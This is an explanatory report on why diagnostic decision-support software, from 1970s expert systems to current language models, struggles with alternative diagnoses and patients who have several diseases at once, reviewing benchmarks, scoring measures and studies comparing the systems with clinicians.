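# Why diagnostic decision-support systems struggle with alternative diagnoses and coexisting conditions

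## What does diagnosing a patient with more than one disease require of a computer system?

A diagnostic decision-support system is software that suggests, ranks or checks diagnoses for a clinician. It takes a patient's symptoms and test results, either typed in by the clinician or read from the medical record, and returns one or more diseases that could explain them. Such systems have existed since the 1970s. The newest use language models, which are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and can read a case and answer in prose. In every generation, developers have struggled with two tasks that come up constantly in medicine: weighing and ruling out alternative diagnoses, and recognising that a patient has several diseases at once.

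For example, a 74-year-old woman with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, might arrive at an emergency department breathless, with swollen ankles and a fever. She has heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into her lungs and legs. She also has pneumonia, an infection of the lung. Her COPD has not flared up, but it is the only one of the three diseases the doctors know about, because it is already in her record. They also have to rule out a lung clot (pulmonary embolism), which is a less common cause of breathlessness than the others but can kill her.

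### From findings to a decision

The doctors start from findings, which are symptoms, physical signs, test results and medical history. A negative finding is something they looked for and did not see. From the findings they draw up a differential diagnosis, the list of candidate explanations. For this woman, a reasonable list is pneumonia, heart failure, a flare-up of her COPD, and a lung clot.

Breathlessness does little to shorten that list, because all four conditions cause it. Her fever suggests pneumonia and her swollen ankles suggest heart failure, but neither sign is reliable at her age. Ray, Birolleau and colleagues (2006), in *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly*, note that older patients with pneumonia may show no signs of infection, and that fluid on the lungs from a failing heart can cause wheezing that resembles airway disease.

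Doctors order tests to tell the candidate diseases apart, and some tests do this better than others. Spencer, Malowa and colleagues (2025), in *Acute breathlessness as a cause of hospitalisation in Malawi*, checked several blood tests against fuller work-ups that included heart ultrasound and chest imaging. Brain natriuretic peptide, a hormone that a strained heart releases, identified heart failure with a score of 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, scored 0.77 for pneumonia. A raised result on one of these tests makes the disease it tests for more likely, but doesn't show whether the patient also has the other.

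The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee, describes diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it and form a working diagnosis, repeating these steps until they know enough to act. They do not need to be certain before they treat, and they also learn from the response to treatment, for example if drugs that drain fluid ease this woman's breathing but her fever persists. In the committee's account, once clinicians have narrowed the list to one or two candidates, they check whether the leading diagnosis explains all the findings and whether a single diagnosis is appropriate at all. Pneumonia would explain the fever and breathlessness but not the swollen ankles. Clinicians do not always make this check, either because they stop considering alternatives once they have a plausible answer (premature closure)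 or because they give too much weight to their first hypothesis (anchoring).

### Rival explanations and coexisting diseases

A differential diagnosis lists the diseases a patient might have, while the concurrent set contains the diseases the patient actually has at the same time. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic patients with one to four conditions each, makes this distinction. Excluding her known COPD, this woman's differential has four entries and her concurrent set has two.

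A system can produce a good differential and a poor concurrent set, or the reverse. A differential exists to make sure that nobody forgets a possibility, so the right diseases need to be on the list, preferably near the top, and an extra wrong candidate does little harm beyond the time and tests spent on it. The concurrent set needs a separate yes or no for each disease, because a wrong yes means needless treatment and a wrong no leaves a disease untreated. A ranked list does not settle these questions, since the ranking does not show how many of the entries are true. A system can also fail in the opposite way, by correctly answering "heart failure and pneumonia" for this woman without ever raising the lung clot. A doctor relying on it would have no prompt to exclude the clot, and would learn only in hindsight that the omission was harmless.

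To choose between alternative diagnoses and also recognize coexisting conditions, a system has to do more than match a patient to the nearest disease description. It has to allow two diseases to be true together, which is hard for a program that rates one disease less likely whenever evidence for another increases. It also has to keep track of findings that the leading diagnosis doesn't explain, use negative findings to remove candidates, and have some basis for deciding when to stop.

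Missing the second disease can leave it untreated. Ray and colleagues followed 514 breathless patients aged 65 or over at a teaching hospital in Paris, and an expert panel later determined each patient's diagnoses from the complete chart. If a patient had two causes, the researchers counted the initial treatment as appropriate only if it covered both, so a patient like this woman needed antibiotics for the pneumonia and drugs such as diuretics for the heart. Initial treatment was inappropriate in 32% of all patients. Of those, 25% died in hospital, compared with 11% of the others. The association held after adjustment for other predictors of death, though an observational study cannot establish that treatment alone caused the difference.

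### How common is comorbidity?

Comorbidity, also called multimorbidity, is the presence of two or more conditions in one patient. Most older people have it, at least in rich countries. Watson, Wiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Multiple Chronic Conditions Among US Adults, By Life Stage*, analysed a large US telephone survey that asked about 12 chronic conditions. In 2023, 78.8% of adults aged 65 and over reported at least two of them, as did 51.4% of all adults. In the older group, 12.4% reported COPD, and nearly all of them (12.1% of the group) also reported another condition.

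The share of people with two or more chronic conditions depends heavily on which conditions are counted. The US list includes obesity and high cholesterol, which many people have without feeling ill. *About half of older adults have two or more chronic conditions* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 49 studies covering 729,043 older people in 22 countries and found a rate of 46%, but results varied widely between studies, with 14% in one Chinese survey and 80% in an Iranian one.

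A more useful figure for diagnosis is how often several diseases cause the same complaint. In the Paris study, 47% of the patients had several diagnoses that explained their breathlessness. In 38 of them, the panel named pneumonia as a cause of the heart-related fluid on the lungs, which is this woman's situation. Spencer and colleagues screened 316 breathless adults in two Malawian hospitals for the same list of causes, whatever the admitting doctor suspected, and 63% had more than one condition. Their mean age was 52, so old age alone does not explain the overlap.

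By contrast, a review article, *Pulmonary Embolism and Respiratory Deterioration in Chronic Cardiopulmonary Disease*, cites a large emergency-department cohort in which physicians attributed less than 10% of breathlessness to mixed heart and lung causes. This figure is not strictly comparable with the higher ones, because "mixed heart and lung" is a narrower category than "any two conditions" and the patients differed. Still, the low figure comes from doctors' own attributions and the high ones from panels or systematic screening, so part of the gap is probably second diseases that nobody looked for.

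Doctors have long argued over whether to look for one diagnosis that explains everything (Occam's razor) or accept that a patient can have several unrelated diseases at once (Hickam's dictum). MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam's Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge* reports on a study in which researchers reviewed 220 published case records from Massachusetts General Hospital and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Every final diagnosis was a unifying one, meaning that one causal story connected the patient's problems, though that story could involve several diseases. The sample is probably biased toward unifying diagnoses, since journals choose such cases partly because they make good puzzles. When the researchers surveyed 265 physicians, 79% rated two unrelated diseases, both causing symptoms, as the least likely way for a patient to have multiple diagnoses.

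This woman's two diseases are probably also connected. *Mortality Trends in Heart Failure and Pneumonia Among US Adults* describes how an infection can trigger acute failure in a weak heart, and reports that people with heart failure have nearly double the risk of pneumonia. Finding pneumonia in a patient like her should therefore raise a computer system's estimated probability of heart failure, but a system that treats the two as competing explanations will lower it.

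### Three families of system

The oldest family consists of rule-based and probabilistic programs, which use medical knowledge written down by experts. A rule-based program applies this knowledge as a sequence of steps. ePOCT+, an algorithm for sick children in primary care that researchers have trialled in Tanzania, takes the clinician through history, examination and a few quick tests, and the answers lead down branches to a diagnosis. A probabilistic program stores weights for how strongly each finding is associated with each disease, and uses them to score the possible diagnoses. INTERNIST-1, which a University of Pittsburgh team began in the 1970s to cover general internal medicine, used such weights, and its successor QMR-DT recast the same knowledge as a formal probability model. Kesmen and colleagues point out that both programs could represent several diseases with shared findings,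 so the idea is decades old. Isabel, a related commercial program, accepts free text and returns a list of possible diagnoses. For this woman, a doctor would type her age, "breathless", "fever" and "swollen ankles", and anything the doctor left out would not affect the result.

Another family of systems learns from patient records or images. Developers collect many past cases with known diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match them. The program picks up the statistical pattern of a disease such as pneumonia without anyone writing down what it looks like. The output is usually a number for each disease on a fixed list. *AI-Based Algorithm to Detect Heart and Lung Disease* sets out a plan for such a system, which would read chest CT scans taken in emergencies. It is meant to address the same confusion that this woman presents, since doctors at first misdiagnose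 about 20% of patients with acute heart failure. A system like this could flag both of her diseases on one scan, but only if its developers had included both on the list.

Language models have no fixed list of diseases and no table of weights that an expert could inspect. A doctor can paste in the whole admission note or have the model question the patient turn by turn. Depending on the request, the same model can return one diagnosis, a ranked differential or a set of coexisting diseases. This makes language models the most flexible of these systems. It also means researchers mostly have to infer from a model's answers whether it is tracking several diagnoses at once.

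### Scoring an answer

Researchers commonly test these systems on vignettes, which are written cases with one correct answer and the relevant findings already selected. The usual measure is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the system's first k suggestions. A looser version counts a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality* (Marcin, Hautz and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled accuracy of 0.7 for programs that generate differentials, meaning that the correct diagnosis was among the suggestions in 70% of cases. This figure does not measure how many wrong suggestions came with it.

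Exact-set recovery, a much stricter measure, is the share of cases in which the system names every disease present and no others. It gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so Kesmen and colleagues also report the Jaccard score, which is the number of diseases in both the true set and the system's answer divided by the number in at least one of them.

Suppose a system returns this ranked list for the woman: pneumonia, COPD flare-up, heart failure, lung clot. If the author of the vignette marked pneumonia as the correct answer, the system scores a hit at top-1. If the author chose heart failure, it misses at top-1 and scores at top-3. As a differential this is a good answer, with both true diseases and the dangerous alternative on it. To score it as a concurrent set, one has to decide how far down the list to read the entries as diseases she has:

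| Entries taken as present | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Exact set? | Jaccard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | 0.50 |
| + COPD flare-up | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | 0.33 |
| + heart failure | 2 | 1 | 0 | No | 0.67 |
| + lung clot | 2 | 2 | 0 | No | 0.50 |

The list has an incorrect diagnosis between the two correct ones, so the answer fails on exact-set recovery at every cut-off, even though it got full marks at top-1.

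The gap between the two kinds of score is large in practice. Kesmen and colleagues gave six language models the complete findings of synthetic patients, built by merging single-disease records. For patients with one condition, the best model named the exact set in 76.5% of cases. The best result was 23% with two conditions, 8.5% with three and 2.5% with four. The findings were sufficient to do much better, since a simple statistical classifier recovered the exact set in 99.5% of the one-condition cases and 79% of the four-condition ones. That classifier had trained on nearly 80,000 cases from the same generator, so its score shows that the task is solvable but isn't a fair comparison with the language models.

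The same team also had the models interview a simulated patient, then scored the answers as a single-diagnosis benchmark would, giving credit for naming at least one true condition. Scores on that measure rose with the number of conditions, since a patient with four diseases has four possible correct answers. On the same cases, the rate at which the models identified the exact set of conditions fell almost to zero.

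## Do clinicians still diagnose better than the software?

Clinicians clearly outperformed the symptom-checker apps of the 2010s. Few researchers compared clinicians with the programs written for doctors, and those who did found no clear winner. Language models have since matched or beaten doctors in several studies, most of which used written records and counted only one diagnosis per patient as correct. Whether clinicians diagnose better than software therefore depends on the setting and on how researchers score a list of diagnoses.

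### Programs written for doctors

Developers tested early programs on hard published cases. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), for example, used 19 case exercises from Massachusetts General Hospital in *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) reports a larger test. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients, and the researchers entered each case into four commercial programs: DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, which grew out of INTERNIST-1. Each program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the experts drew up their own lists for the same patients.

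The programs suggested the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. Only 19% to 37% of their suggestions were relevant, and on average they suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists. But each program also added about two diagnoses per case that the experts found relevant and had not thought of. A doctor could get useful reminders from these programs but would have to discard most of their suggestions. Because the experts set the standard, the study doesn't show how an ordinary doctor would have scored on the same cases.

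Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, pooled the research on 11 such programs. The programs' average accuracy matches the 70% quoted earlier, but the rates in individual studies ranged from 25% to 98%. Only seven studies compared a program with people, six with doctors and one with students. The programs did better by 0.12 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.30 in the clinicians' favour to 0.53 in the programs' favour, so either side could have a moderate advantage.

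Long lists helped the programs reach that average. QMR averaged 48 diagnoses per case in one study and Meditel more than 40 in two others, while the newer Isabel averaged 13 in one study and 30 in another. The correct diagnosis came first in 28% and 23% of cases in the two studies that reported this. It was in the top ten in 44% to 78% of cases. Some researchers also measured completeness, the share of a reference differential that appeared on the program's list, and found values from 22% to 89%.

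Riches and colleagues rated most of the studies at high risk of bias, often because of how the researchers had chosen the cases, and software manufacturers had funded some of the studies. Clinicians used the program in real time in only three of the 36 articles. This evidence is too weak to show whether clinicians diagnosed better or worse than the programs.

### Symptom checkers

The strongest result in favour of clinicians comes from a 2016 comparison with symptom-checker apps, which are meant for patients. According to Harvard Medical School's *Doc Versus Machine*, 234 physicians diagnosed 45 vignettes, with at least 20 physicians on each, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 23 apps. The physicians put the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time, against 34% for the apps, and in their top three 84% of the time, against 51%.

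The physicians outperformed the symptom checkers without much of the information they normally use. Fierce Healthcare's *In face-off, human doctors more accurate than symptom checker apps* notes that the vignettes gave the medical history but no examination findings or laboratory results, and that about half of the physicians were still in training. ACEP Now, an emergency physicians' magazine, reports that 19 of the vignettes described uncommon conditions. The physicians' lead was larger on uncommon and severe conditions than on common, milder ones.

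This is good evidence that doctors diagnosed better than consumer apps in 2016. It is weak evidence about QMR or DXplain, which the researchers did not test, and no evidence about language models, which came later.

### DXplain against two language models

DXplain, which dates from the 1980s, is still in use. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared it with two language models, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. The team works at the Massachusetts General Hospital laboratory that built DXplain, so it had an interest in the result. The 36 test cases were difficult, unpublished cases from real patients, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Each system could list up to 25 diagnoses per case.

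The language models received the cases as written. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so six physicians first marked the findings, three to a case, and two of the researchers translated them into DXplain's terms. The physicians largely agreed on what the findings were but not on which ones were relevant. In a sample of the cases, only 20% of the findings that at least one physician considered relevant were marked by all three, and half were marked by only one.

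With all findings entered, including laboratory results, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 26 of the 36 cases (72%), ChatGPT in 23 (64%) and Gemini in 21 (58%). None of the differences was statistically significant, and 36 cases are too few to show whether differences of this size are real. When the researchers entered only the findings that physicians had judged relevant, which is how doctors use the program now, DXplain dropped to 23 cases, level with ChatGPT. Without laboratory results, all the systems did worse, and the language models found the correct diagnosis in about 40% of cases.

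The systems also missed different diagnoses. Across all versions of the cases, DXplain missed nine, and each language model found four of those. DXplain found seven of the 12 that ChatGPT missed. One of DXplain's misses was an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, in a patient who had had chest pain for three weeks. DXplain's knowledge base treated a long illness as stronger evidence against dissection than it is. An expert can find and correct such a fault in DXplain's tables, but not in a language model.

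Feldman and colleagues' test included no physicians and scored only whether the correct diagnosis was on the list, without judging the other 24 entries. It showed that an older kind of program kept pace with the language models of early 2024.

### Two 2026 studies that seem to conflict

Two papers published in April 2026 left opposite impressions. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) concluded that nobody should yet rely on language models for unsupervised decisions with patients, largely because they are poor at differential diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reported that a language model produced better differential diagnoses than two senior physicians on real emergency cases.

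Rao and colleagues gave 21 models 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, with questions on the differential diagnosis, then on tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The questions are "select all that apply", and medical students marked the models' answers against the manual's key. The models' failure rates on differential-diagnosis questions were often above 80%, although their overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%.

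Both figures can be true because they use different scales. The failure rate counts a question as failed unless the model gave every correct option and no wrong one. The accuracy figure appears to include credit for partly correct answers, since models scored only about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions by that measure. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get all ten right in only about 20% of attempts (0.85 to the tenth power) and fail the other 80%. These inputs are invented, but any all-or-nothing score falls in this way as the number of items grows. For the same reason, systems are less likely to identify the exact set of diseases when a patient has several.

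Brodeur and colleagues ran several experiments, most of them on written cases with o1-preview, an early version of a model that OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. For the emergency cases they used the full version, o1. They drew patients at random from two weeks of emergency admissions to the general medical wards or intensive care at a Boston hospital. Two internists read each patient's entire record, including later visits, and recorded the final diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), describes their methods more fully.

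The researchers then gave o1 and two other internists the text in the record at three points in the patient's stay, and each wrote a differential. The researchers cut every list to at most five diagnoses so that the model could not score higher by listing dozens. The two internists who had set the final diagnoses scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and they could rarely tell. The table shows the share of the 76 cases in which the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

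| Point in the emergency visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse's first assessment (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was ahead of the better physician by nine patients, but at admission by only two. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission. The later records also included the treating doctors' assessments, so some of the improvement for everyone probably came from reading what those doctors already suspected.

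### Why the results differ

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the scoring. For the 74-year-old woman with pneumonia and heart failure, a model might answer "pneumonia, heart failure, COPD flare-up" and leave out a lung clot. If the answer key for the differential lists all four conditions, the model fails the question under the rule that Rao and colleagues used. If the recorded final diagnosis is pneumonia, the same answer gets the top score from Brodeur and colleagues. Together, the two papers suggest that the language models tested were good at getting the right disease onto a short list but rarely reproduced an expert's whole list.

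The models also ran under different conditions. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings switched off to compare the base models. These settings let a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, as o1 does by default. Leaving them off probably lowered some scores, but it does not fully explain the models' difficulty with differential diagnosis. Models that developers had optimised for reasoning did better on the team's combined score, at 0.76 against 0.67 for the others, but differential diagnosis was still their weak point.

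Rao and colleagues also gave no physicians the test, and they state that they did not design the study to compare models with people. They write that clinicians preserve uncertainty while language models settle too early on one answer, but their data cannot support the claim about clinicians. Nobody knows how often a practising doctor would get every option right on those 29 cases. A failure rate of 80% is a serious warning against treating a model's differential as complete, but it isn't evidence that doctors do better.

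The comparison in the emergency cases also has limits. It covered two internists at one hospital, who had only text to work from and could not see how ill the patient looked, hear the patient's breathing or ask a question. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that emergency decisions often centre more on how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them than on the exact diagnosis.

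The vignette results for o1-preview are more mixed than the headline suggests. On 143 difficult case conferences from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, the model listed the correct diagnosis in 78% and put it first in 52%. On 101 of these cases, it beat an earlier physician baseline. It was also tested on six cases, never made public, from the set that Berner and colleagues used in 1994. Scoring gave points for evidence against a diagnosis as well as for it, so this test comes closer to measuring how well someone weighs alternatives. The model's median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians who could use ordinary reference tools, but with only six cases the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-4 alone had scored 92% on the same cases in an earlier trial, and a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that its 16-point lead over those physicians was significant.

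The model showed no significant advantage on the measure that matters most for safety, which is how many of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss it lists. Brodeur and colleagues took 18 teaching cases for which physicians had already identified these diagnoses, and checked how many appeared in each differential at the first presentation. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, senior physicians or trainees. In a quarter of the cases, it listed 62% or fewer of them.

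In the letter *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a physician writing as allenlimd objects that the model's large lead in another experiment, on treatment decisions, may not reflect better judgement than the physicians'. allenlimd also calls the emergency experiment "well-engineered", and it is the paper's best evidence that a language model can outdo doctors on real records.

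### Patients in a primary care clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that had to collect the patient's history itself, whereas in both earlier studies someone else had already questioned the patient. The system, AMIE, which Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models, interviewed patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. It then gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. Eight weeks after the appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patients' charts and decided on the final diagnosis.

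AMIE's differential included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the appointment. The diagnosis was among its top three for 75% of them and came first for 56%. Other internists, who did not know which differentials came from AMIE and which from the clinicians, found no significant difference in quality. They also rated the treatment plans as equally safe and appropriate, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

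The clinicians and AMIE were not compared on equal terms. The clinicians could examine the patient, which AMIE could not. They could also read AMIE's chat and its list of diagnoses beforehand, and they reported missing the chance in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned. Some of the clinicians' differentials may therefore include AMIE's ideas. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reference answer often depended on the judgement of a clinician who may have seen AMIE's suggestions. The researchers reported how often AMIE listed the final diagnosis but gave no matching figure for the clinicians.

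The patients were also easier to diagnose than many. Each had a single main complaint, and clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. They also required participants to have a computer, which probably partly explains why they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. The woman with pneumonia and heart failure would not have qualified. The study is good evidence that a language model can take a usable history from real patients with fairly simple problems, but it gives little indication of how well the model would perform with patients who have several active diseases.

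### A senior specialist

In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) found that one clinician did much better than the models, at least on one kind of question. They used 125 questions from the examination that doctors in China must pass to perform prenatal ultrasound screening. The questions were answered by a chief physician with more than 15 years in the field, an attending physician with five to eight years of experience, and three language models (ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4).

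Overall, the chief physician scored 90%, the models 84% to 86% and the attending physician 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. On the 20 questions that described a clinical case, the chief physician scored 95%, Grok 4 scored 70%, the attending physician 65% and the other two models 60% each.

Guo and colleagues interpret the chief physician's 25-point lead on the single vignettes as a gap in clinical reasoning, but their results on 47 linked questions count against that. These questions reveal a case step by step, and the researchers rank them as more demanding than the vignettes. Grok 4 scored 96% on them and the chief physician 94%. The 25-point gap on the vignettes amounts to five questions, and only one doctor represented each level of experience. The chief physician led the attending physician by 30 points on the vignettes, so the result depends a great deal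 on which doctor the software is compared with.

The examination also included 21 questions with more than one correct answer, the format closest to the one Rao and colleagues used. The chief physician got 71% of these right, while the attending physician and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got 81%. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that experienced doctors also make mistakes when they must pick out every correct option.

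### Which tasks favour whom

Language models have done best against doctors early in a case, when the information is brief and written and the doctor is a generalist reading someone else's notes. Doctors close much of the gap as more information is added to the record. Language models have also caught up on rare diseases. In 2016, physicians beat symptom checkers most easily on rare conditions, but a decade later a language model outscored physicians on journal case conferences, which tend to feature unusual illnesses.

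Clinicians are still better at choosing practical and affordable treatment plans, and a senior specialist may still do better on cases within that specialty. Clinicians may also do better when they can see and examine the patient, but these studies do not settle this. Doctors in the emergency comparison could not see or examine patients, and the clinic study did not isolate the effect of doing so.

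All of these findings describe software that has since been superseded. Feldman and colleagues tested models from early 2024, o1 dates from December 2024, and AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5. The newest models Rao and colleagues tested included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer generations. In that test, later releases from the same company generally scored higher than earlier ones, so current models would probably do better on the same questions. But the weakness in differential diagnosis persisted across the generations tested, and a newer model could score higher on average while still leaving diagnoses off its lists.

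A bigger problem is that almost none of this research scores whether all of a patient's coexisting diseases were identified. The emergency and clinic studies each recorded one final diagnosis per patient. The comparison of DXplain with language models scored whether one diagnosis appeared on a list of 25. Rao and colleagues required complete answers, but on the differential questions these listed diseases to consider rather than diseases the patient had.

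In a study of this kind, a doctor and a language model could both get full marks on the woman's case by answering only "pneumonia". This may matter, because a 1985 evaluation of a program called RECONSIDER, cited by Riches and colleagues, used 797 hospital cases and found lower retrieval rates in patients with multiple diagnoses.

There is no good reason to assume that clinicians are much better at recognizing alternative diagnoses and coexisting conditions. In the Paris study, doctors initially treated about a third of breathless older patients inappropriately. Researchers would have to test doctors and software on the same patients, and score both on every disease present, to find out which misses the second disease more often.

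## What do clinicians use that the software is not given?

In most of the comparisons above, doctors and software read the same written case. A doctor treating a patient has more information, such as how the patient looks, the answers to questions nobody else thought to ask, and what happens over the following hours. Much of this never reaches a diagnostic system, which gives clinicians an advantage, though they do not always use it well.

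### Examining and questioning the patient

A doctor at the 74-year-old woman's bedside can see how hard she is breathing and whether she can finish a sentence. Crackles over one patch of lung suggest pneumonia, while crackles at the base of both lungs suggest fluid from a failing heart. Both her ankles are swollen, whereas a single swollen calf would make the doctor worry about a clot. A diagnostic system has these findings only if someone examines her and enters the results.

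Language models do not always ask for such findings, even when they can. In *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 608 neurosurgery examination questions into simulated consultations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the doctor, and a second AI agent played the patient. Of the 218 questions that did not rely on an image, 73% included objective findings such as examination or laboratory results, but GPT-4o asked for them in fewer than a third of cases. Without answer options to choose from, it reached the correct diagnosis in 30% of these conversations, compared with 78% when it read the whole case at once. Adding an agent that supplied examination and test results on request raised accuracy to 62%. Access to these results therefore recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The rest of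 the loss probably came from having to piece the case together in conversation.

Ten neurosurgery residents tried a sample of the same simulated cases. Without answer options, they diagnosed 70% correctly and GPT-4o 28%, and the residents needed fewer exchanges. With options, they did about equally well. Each resident answered only eight questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because a person or model given a list of options can see which diseases to ask about.

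Without such a list, choosing a good question depends on having the alternatives in mind. A doctor might ask this woman how many pillows she sleeps on, because people with heart failure often cannot breathe comfortably lying flat. The doctor might also ask about recent surgery or a long journey, since both raise the risk of a clot. She probably wouldn't volunteer any of this, because she has no reason to connect it with her breathing.

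Clinicians also had a clear lead in psychiatry, where diagnosis depends heavily on the interview. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The trainees averaged 27 percentage points more than the best model built for medicine on five objective measures of competence, and the experts 37 points more. The experts also scored higher than any model for interviewing, which the researchers attributed to more efficient, goal-directed questions. But the best models scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour, at 3.14 against 2.54.

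Other evidence is less favourable to clinicians. In *AgentClinic*, another set of simulated consultations, three physicians averaged 54%, between GPT-4 at 52% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 62%. The physicians' average had a margin of error of 28.5 points either way, so it is weak evidence about doctors in general. AMIE, the Google system in the Boston clinic study, also took usable histories from real patients. Poor questioning may therefore be a weakness of particular models rather than of all language models.

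### How the illness develops

The same symptom can mean different things depending on how fast it came on. Breathlessness that starts within minutes suggests a clot more than pneumonia, which usually develops over hours or days. Heart failure may build up over weeks. A system can use timing only if it has both the information and a sensible way to weigh it, which DXplain lacked when it missed the aortic dissection.

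Doctors also compare a patient's condition with what is usual for that patient. This woman has COPD, so she may be a little breathless every day, and doctors need to know how much worse she is than usual. Her family doctor may know that a month ago she could climb her stairs without stopping. An oxygen reading that would be alarming in another patient may be normal for her. Software connected to her medical record could compare today's readings with old ones, but a vignette often gives only one set.

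How a patient's condition changes over time can serve as a test, as when diuretics ease this woman's breathing but not her fever. *A Novel Diagnostic Decision Support System for Medical Professionals* reports how a prototype program performed over the hospital stays of 20 patients. The correct diagnosis was among its top five suggestions in 57% of cases at the first visit and 75% to 80% at later ones, probably because the doctors had collected more information by then. The researchers named multimorbidity as one of the biggest obstacles, since the prototype seemed to look for one main diagnosis.

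A trial of treatment only helps if doctors act on the result. *Delayed diagnosis of pulmonary angiosarcoma in a patient presenting with recurrent hemoptysis* describes a patient who kept coughing up blood. The doctors attributed the shadows on the lung images to heart failure, and kept to that explanation even though the images looked worse after diuretics. They also gave antibiotics for presumed pneumonia. The patient had a rare cancer that explained everything. In a case review for the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, Mull and co-authors list early treatment on a presumed diagnosis and coexisting conditions that complicate diagnosis among the factors that make diagnostic error more likely.

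### Facts that nobody anticipated

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that a formula leaves out. In his example, a formula predicts very accurately that a certain person will go to the cinema every week. If the person breaks a leg, anyone who hears about it will expect the person to stay at home, but the formula's prediction stays the same because it has no entry for broken legs. Its designers cannot solve the problem by adding entries, because the list of such facts is endless.

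In this woman's case, a neighbour might mention that her boiler has been giving off fumes. Carbon monoxide poisoning would then join the differential, although nothing in her temperature or ankles suggests it. A program that accepts only terms from a fixed vocabulary may have no way to record the remark. Language models have largely removed that obstacle because they can take account of an unexpected sentence, but someone still has to hear the remark and write it down.

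Meehl meant the broken leg as an exception to his broader argument that simple formulas usually predict at least as well as clinicians do. A doctor who overrides the formula for every odd detail will reject many correct predictions.

Doctors have to make that judgement constantly, because real patients have findings that turn out to be unimportant. A column in BMJ Future Health (2026) contrasts constructed cases, which usually have a right answer, with patients whose symptoms point to several diseases or fit none. The columnist describes sorting these symptoms, setting some aside for now, and deciding when it is safe to leave one unexplained. If the woman's working diagnosis is pneumonia, her swollen ankles might be unimportant or might be the only sign of heart failure, so setting them aside is reasonable only if the doctor comes back to them.

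### When someone else has sorted the findings

Much of this sorting is done before a case becomes a vignette. Someone who writes "fever, swollen ankles, raised natriuretic peptide" has decided that these findings matter and that the patient's sore knee does not. The wording also helps, since "crackles at both lung bases" is already an interpretation of a sound. Doctors also sort findings when they type them into a program. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may enter the fever and omit the swollen ankles, and the program will then return a list that seems to confirm the suspicion. The physicians in the DXplain comparison often disagreed about which findings were relevant, so two doctors could get different lists for the same patient.

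Johri and colleagues (2025) tested how language models perform without this help, using a method called CRAFT-MD. According to Harvard Medical School, where part of the team works, they took 2,000 vignettes covering common primary-care conditions and 12 medical specialties. They had each model question an AI agent that played the patient, rather than showing the model the vignette. A second agent graded the diagnosis, and human experts reviewed the encounters.

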